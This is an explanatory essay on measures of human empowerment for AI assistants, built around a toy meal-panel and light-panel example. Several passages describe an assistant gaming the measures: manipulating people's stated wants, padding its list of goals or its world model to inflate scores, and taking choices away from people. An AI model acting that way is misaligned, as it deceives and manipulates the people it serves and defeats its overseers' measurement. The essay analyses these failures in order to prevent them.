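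The floor can rise when people get what they want less often. If the meal service's success rate fell from 25%, the chance rate, to 0, the floor would rise from 0 to 0.42 bits, because a rate of 0 also differs from chance. Anyone using the floor as a warning should therefore also check that the success rate is above chance.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want the satisfaction floor used to monitor a system and not to train it, because rewarding a system on a measurement gives it a reason to corrupt the measurement. An assistant trained on the satisfaction floor could score well by making people fail consistently. Even if the designers rewarded it only for success above chance, it could persuade people to say they wanted whatever it was about to provide, and the records would show them getting what they asked for even though the assistant had chosen it.

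## Which possible goals should count, and how much?

The goal-weighted measures work with any collection of goals, and the collection determines which panel the assistant connects. For POWER, this depends on how much weight each kind of goal gets. When an outcome's value mixes the meal and the light pattern, the assistant connects the light panel once the patterns get more than about 37.5% of the weight. The threshold is the same when some of the possible goals concern only the lights and the rest concern only the meal. A designer therefore doesn't need precise weights here, as long as they are confident that hidden lights deserve less than a third of the total.

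Individual power uses an unweighted list of goals, so it depends on how many goals of each kind are on the list. Suppose the list has the four meals and all 1,024 patterns. With the meal panel connected, the person can get any of the meals, and the board keeps its existing pattern, which is also on the list, for a total of 5 attainable goals, or 2.32 bits. With the light panel connected, they can get any pattern plus the kitchen's meal, for a total of 1,025 goals, or 10 bits. The assistant would choose the lights even if the list had only five patterns.

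| Goals on the list | Meal panel (bits) | Light panel (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 meals | 2 | 0 |
| The 1,024 patterns | 0 | 10 |
| The 4 meals and the 1,024 patterns | 2.32 | 10.00 |
| The 4,096 combinations of meal and pattern | 2 | 10 |
| Every possible set of those combinations | 4,095.91 | 4,096.00 |

Heitzig and Potham define a goal as a set of states, which would allow every possible set to count, as in the last row. Someone who can bring about four outcomes can satisfy any set that contains at least one of them, or 15 of every 16 sets. Someone with 1,024 outcomes can satisfy almost all of them. Including so many broad goals shrinks the gap to 0.09 bits, but the lights still score higher.

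Weighting the goals would help. With the four meals and the 1,024 patterns on the list, the assistant would connect the meal panel if each pattern counted for less than 1/341 of a meal. The patterns together could then hold up to 43% of the total weight, which is close to the threshold for POWER. If every goal counted equally, the patterns would hold 99.6%, because ten lights can form far more patterns than the kitchen has meals.

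### The argument for counting options

Economists were arguing about this before anyone applied it to AI assistants. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, describe the general problem as how a ranking of sets relates to a ranking of the things in them. When the sets are menus that a person can choose from, one can rank them by how much freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for such a ranking:

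- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that anyone who accepts all three has to rank menus by counting the options, which they called a "naive principle".

Applied to the panels, the proof starts from two comparisons: soup alone offers as much freedom as pattern 1 alone, and curry alone as much as pattern 2 alone. Adding curry to both sides of the first shows that {soup, curry} offers as much freedom as {pattern 1, curry}. Adding pattern 1 to both sides of the second shows that {pattern 1, curry} offers as much as {pattern 1, pattern 2}. A choice of two meals therefore offers as much freedom as a choice of two patterns. Repeating these steps shows the same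 for four meals and four patterns, so the lights, which have a fifth pattern, offer more freedom than the meals.

In a world without chance, channel capacity ranks menus in exactly this way, by counting the outcomes they offer. Individual power, which rests on similar axioms, counts goals instead if every goal is either certain or impossible. Counting goals rather than outcomes is an improvement only if somebody has already excluded the unimportant goals.

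There are two reasons to count options even if nobody wants them. A government that bans a book nobody wants to read still takes away a freedom, and a measure that ignored unwanted options would miss that loss. Also, if someone has to judge which options count, that person can dismiss other people's freedoms as trivial.

### Options that people value

Amartya Sen, whose capability approach inspired individual power, objected that freedom depends on how people value their options. Three meals that someone finds bad, awful and gruesome give them less freedom than three they find good, excellent and superb. The example also counts against treating all one-option menus as equal, since having only the gruesome meal is surely worse than having only the superb one.

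The capability approach counts functionings, which Silva-Leander's *Measuring Freedom* defines as "beings", such as being literate, and "doings", such as riding a bicycle, that people have reason to value. Heitzig and Potham kept the idea of capability but dropped the condition that people have reason to value what they are capable of. That condition would exclude the lights.

The philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar argument about restrictions in his 1979 essay *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*. At the time, Albania had banned religion and Britain had not, but Albania probably had far fewer traffic lights. Everyone in a busy city has to stop at red lights, but only some people worship in public, so a count of restricted acts might make Albania the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd and concluded that we can't compare freedoms without judging which purposes are more significant.

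Individual power would have the same problem if its list of goals were chosen carelessly. Suppose the list contains one goal for worshipping in public and fifty for driving through particular junctions without stopping, all of them attainable. Banning worship would reduce the person's power by 0.03 bits. Putting up traffic lights at ten of the junctions would reduce it by 0.31 bits, about ten times as much.

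A measure can also take people's values into account in a way that leaves no role for choice. If a menu is only as good as the person's favourite item on it, someone whose favourite is soup loses nothing when the assistant takes everything else away. Suppes, in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, objects that scoring decisions like this means "eliminating the concept of freedom". He also points out that it breaks an axiom much like Pattanaik and Xu's rule about adding the same option to two menus. For someone who prefers soup to a sandwich, and curry to both, soup alone is a better menu than a sandwich alone, but the two menus become equally good once curry is added to each.

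Dropping that axiom seems right here, because a person who is going to order curry doesn't care what else is available. Without it, Pattanaik and Xu's proof no longer works, so freedom doesn't have to be measured by counting options. But the measure still has to consider more than one set of preferences, or it will again fail to capture freedom.

Foster (2011), in *Freedom, Opportunity, and Well-Being*, sorts the methods by whether they use no preferences, one set of preferences or several. Counting the options uses no preferences, and looking at the best option uses one set. An assistant that maximises capacity is doing the first, and one that infers the person's goal and serves it is doing the second. POWER and individual power use several sets of preferences.

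### Tastes a person might have later

The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 how several possible sets of preferences can lead to a single score. Imagine someone who books a restaurant for next week and doesn't know what they will feel like eating. Kreps assumed that the person ranks menus consistently, and that the ranking satisfies two conditions:

- Adding options never makes a menu worse.
- If adding some options to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either.

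Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if by the formula

V(*A*) = Σ over *t* of [max over *x* in *A* of *u*(*x*, *t*)]

Here *A* is the menu, *t* is a taste the person might have when they choose, and *u*(*x*, *t*) is how much they would like option *x* given that taste. If one possible taste values soup at 1 and curry at 0, and another values curry at 1 and soup at 0, a menu with both dishes scores 2 and soup alone scores 1. Dividing by the number of tastes gives an average attainable value, which POWER is based on.

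Kreps offered the formula to explain why people like to keep options open, not to measure freedom. But it suggests a way for an assistant to choose which goals to count, because the possible tastes come from the person's own ranking of menus. Suppose someone who will be having soup doesn't care whether they can also set the hidden lights. The formula then implies that, under every taste they might have, they would be indifferent between one pattern of lights and another with their soup. The assistant can therefore find out that the choice of pattern is trivial without finding out what the person wants to eat.

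This is a nice feature, though it probably works less well with real people than with the person in the theorem. Many people would accept control of the lights just in case, if they didn't have to give anything up. It would be better to ask whether they would give up anything for it. The assistant also couldn't ask about every menu, since 4,096 possible outcomes make 2^4096 menus.

The formula also lets gains for one taste make up for losses to another. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 2010) starts from a collection of possible preferences too, but one menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another only if it is at least as good under every set of preferences in the collection, so no weights are needed. If nobody in the collection cares about the lights, the meal panel passes this test however many patterns there are, because the person can always order whatever the kitchen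 would have served. But if the collection includes one lighting designer who cares more about the pattern than the meal, neither panel passes, and the assistant has no reason to choose either. The test closely resembles Turner's non-obstruction, and it too depends on whose preferences are in the collection.

### Could every state of the world be a goal?

Heitzig and Potham (2025) rejected making every state a goal, although it would avoid having to judge what matters. They called the idea "implausibly specific" and said it would work poorly when somebody refined the world model.

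To see the problem, suppose the assistant's model used to record only which meal the person got. A more detailed model also records where the kitchen puts a sprig of parsley on the soup, with 1,024 possible positions. The food and the buttons haven't changed, but one goal has become 1,024. For someone who always presses the right button on the meal panel, the scores are:

| What the model records | Individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | Individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
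|---|---|---|---|
| Only the meal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The parsley too, which lands at random | 1.59 | 2 | 2 |
| The parsley too, which the person places | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

When the parsley lands at random, the person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting soup with the parsley in any particular place. The squares of those chances add up to 1/1,024, whereas soup used to contribute 1. The assistant would now lose almost nothing by taking soup off the menu, only because its model became more accurate. Capacity doesn't have this problem. Individual power with an exponent of 1 wouldn't either, but the reliability axiom rules out that exponent.

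The parsley also affects POWER if every state has its own independent value. When the parsley lands at random, the value of choosing soup is an average over many states, so it is almost always about 0.5. The expected value of the best of the four meals then falls from 0.80 to about 0.77. If the person can place the parsley, that expected value rises to 0.999.

As with capacity, someone can fix this by deciding to group all the plates of soup together. If the goal is the set of all states with soup in them, the person's score stays the same however detailed the model becomes.

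Heitzig and Potham's main proposal leaves open which goals to count. The 2026 axioms require only that every state satisfy at least one goal. A list of goals based on what is for dinner meets this requirement if it includes "nothing yet", and so does a list based on light patterns, but the assistant would connect different panels depending on which list it used. A list whose only goal is that something happens would also qualify, and everyone would always score 0 bits on it.

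In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham return to the idea of making every state a goal. Their reason is that a list of goals can be distorted, by mistake or through manipulation, for example because some goals come in many more variations than others. If the goals come directly from the states in the world model, nobody has to draw up a list. The simplest case is a world that never returns to an earlier state and in which a person heading for a distant goal aims for one next state at a time. Individual power then follows from

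2^I(*s*) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ over *s′* of [P(*s′* | *s*, aiming for *s′*)^ζ × 2^I(*s′*)]

The 1 is for the present state, which the person has already attained. If γ is 1 and the person makes no mistakes, the meal panel gives 1 + 4 = 5 and the light panel gives 1 + 1,024 = 1,025. The scores are therefore 2.32 and 10 bits, the same as for the list of all the meals and patterns. The four rooms and seven switches give a similar result. Over three steps, if entering a room ends the episode, the switches score 9.19 bits and the working doors 4, compared with capacities of 9 and 3.70.

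The formula is easier to compute than the usual one because it has no separate sum over goals, and it still allows for human error. But for someone who makes no errors, it roughly counts possible futures, and the assistant again prefers the lights.

This will happen with any rule that uses only the structure of the world and prefers more options to fewer. Suppose we swap the labels, so that the panel with 1,024 buttons controls dinner and the one with 4 buttons controls the lights. The map of states and transitions is the same, but now the assistant ought to connect the other panel, so no formula that uses only the map can get both cases right. The assistant's model of human behaviour doesn't supply the missing information either, because it predicts that someone who wanted pattern 517 would press button 517, but not how likely anyone is to want that pattern.

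### Favouring goals that are simple to describe

Harms's distribution gives more weight to simpler values. To use it, the designer needs a way to measure simplicity but doesn't need to know anything about people. The usual way is to write each value function as a computer program and halve the function's weight for every extra bit in the program's length.

Unfortunately, many trivial goals are easy to describe. A program that rewards having as many lights on as possible only has to add up ten numbers. One that rewards a good curry has to specify what a curry is, and perhaps what it means for a person to enjoy one. If the lights program takes 50 bits and the curry program takes 1,000, the lights goal gets 2^950 times the weight. Many other short programs also reward patterns of lights, such as having none on or every second one. With this distribution, the assistant would therefore connect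 the light panel.

Writing the programs in a language that already has a word for curry could reverse the result. Theorists often set the choice of language aside, because translating programs from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. But here that number could be hundreds of bits, and each bit changes the weight by a factor of two. A language with short words for the things people care about would be a good choice, but a designer would need to know what those things are to build it.

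### Goals that people in general have

A designer could also find out what people usually want. Heitzig and Potham suggest taking the list of goals from a large language model, which has learned about typical human goals from text. They point out that this requires statistics about people in general but no data on the person the assistant serves. They hope it will also reduce the harm from wrong models of individuals' goals.

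Researchers have made some progress on collecting goals and putting them into a form that a machine can use. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) gathered goals that people had invented for play, as scored single-player games. They represented each goal as a program that produces a reward, and generated new goals that resemble the human ones.

Data on what people want would probably exclude most of the trivial goals, since hardly anybody has ever wanted to control lights that no one can see. Some would remain, because people enjoy inventing arbitrary goals and would soon have dozens if someone gave them a board of lights to play with. So the data would need to include how much people care about each goal, as well as whether they ever have it.

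The way people talk about goals can also distort the list. People seldom mention things they take for granted, so a language model asked what people want might list two hundred kinds of curry but have at most one entry for being able to leave the building. Without weights, the assistant would have far more reason to protect people's choice of curry than their ability to leave.

Weighting each goal by how common it is creates a different problem, because it barely counts the loss of a rare but essential goal. Suppose 1% of a canteen's customers can eat only one of its dishes, and nobody else ever wants that dish. If the assistant removes it, the total weight of attainable goals falls by 1%, or about 0.01 bits. Giving most weight to whoever has the least power, as Heitzig and Potham do, doesn't help if the assistant uses the same population data for everyone. It then calculates the same small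 loss for every customer, including those who can no longer eat anything the canteen serves.

### Learning what this person wants

To protect that customer, the assistant would have to learn something about them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle course in which the assistant starts with no idea what the person wants and updates its beliefs as it observes them. The measure would then use an average over goals, weighted by those beliefs, in place of the plain sum:

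I(*s*) = log₂ Σ p(*g*) C(*s*, *g*)^ζ

A designer could shift the assistant toward preserving options or toward serving the person's inferred goal by changing how fast it learns and forgets.

In the panel example, the assistant's behaviour can change quickly. If the person presses the right meal button 98% of the time and the exponent is 2, the meal panel scores log₂ 0.98², or −0.06 bits, whatever the assistant believes. The best possible score is now 0. If the assistant instead connects the lights and has the kitchen serve soup, it scores the logarithm of the probability that the person wants soup. At first that probability is 25%, which gives −2 bits, so the assistant connects the meal panel. After a long run of soup orders, the probability may be 97%. Serving soup then scores −0.04 bits, so the assistant takes the choice away to prevent the occasional wrong button press.

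After that, the assistant no longer sees what the person orders, so it may not notice if their taste changes. Forgetting can prevent this. If the assistant forgets fast enough that its confidence in soup never goes above 95%, serving soup scores at most −0.07 bits, and the person keeps the meal panel.

As the assistant learns about a person, it should eventually rule out most trivial goals, because the person won't act on them. This requires the assistant to recognise indifference. If it assumes that everyone who uses the light panel wants some particular pattern, it will interpret an idle press of button 517 as evidence that the person wants pattern 517.

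This approach brings back the difficulties of inferring goals from behaviour, which individual power was supposed to avoid. Asking people won't always solve this problem, since Taylor argued that they can be wrong about which of their purposes matter most. Once the assistant's beliefs about a person affect its score, it also has an incentive to influence what they want, for example by persuading them to prefer a dish that is easy to provide. Harms was trying to avoid this kind of incentive by fixing the distribution in advance.

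### An assistant that can change its own list

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot that maximises people's ability to attain goals can also game the choice of which goals to count. They study this failure and a way to fix it through the system's design in a companion manuscript.

This could happen under the formula for individual power. Suppose the assistant has connected the lights and the kitchen is serving soup. If the list of goals contains only the four meals, the person scores 0 bits. Now the assistant adds 1,023 goals that soup also satisfies, such as "something hot", "something in a bowl" and "something that isn't a sandwich". The score rises to 10 bits, although the person still has no say over dinner. Connecting the meal panel without changing the list would have raised the score to only 2 bits.

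Using an average instead of a sum wouldn't prevent this. Soup would satisfy 1,024 of the 1,027 goals, so serving it to everyone would score −0.004 bits, just below the maximum of 0. A rule against duplicate goals wouldn't help much either, because a goal is a set of states, and two sets that differ only in a state that never occurs are still different goals.

An assistant could do the same thing by changing its world model. If every state counts as a goal, the assistant can raise the score by making fine distinctions among the outcomes the person can control and lumping together the ones they can't.

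Heitzig and Potham worry that training might produce "convenient" sets of goals as well as convenient models of the world. If a system learns its list of goals while receiving rewards for a high score, it will tend to end up with a list that yields a high score, even without planning to.

As a precaution, people can settle the list of goals before the assistant starts work, and keep both the list and the level of detail in the world model out of its control. They could also draw up several lists independently and have the assistant take only actions that do well on all of them. In the panels example, this would work as long as each list gave most of its weight to dinner.

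But a list that the assistant can't change will go out of date. A list written in 1900 of everything people might want would not have included learning to write software, and an assistant working from it would have had no reason to keep that possible.
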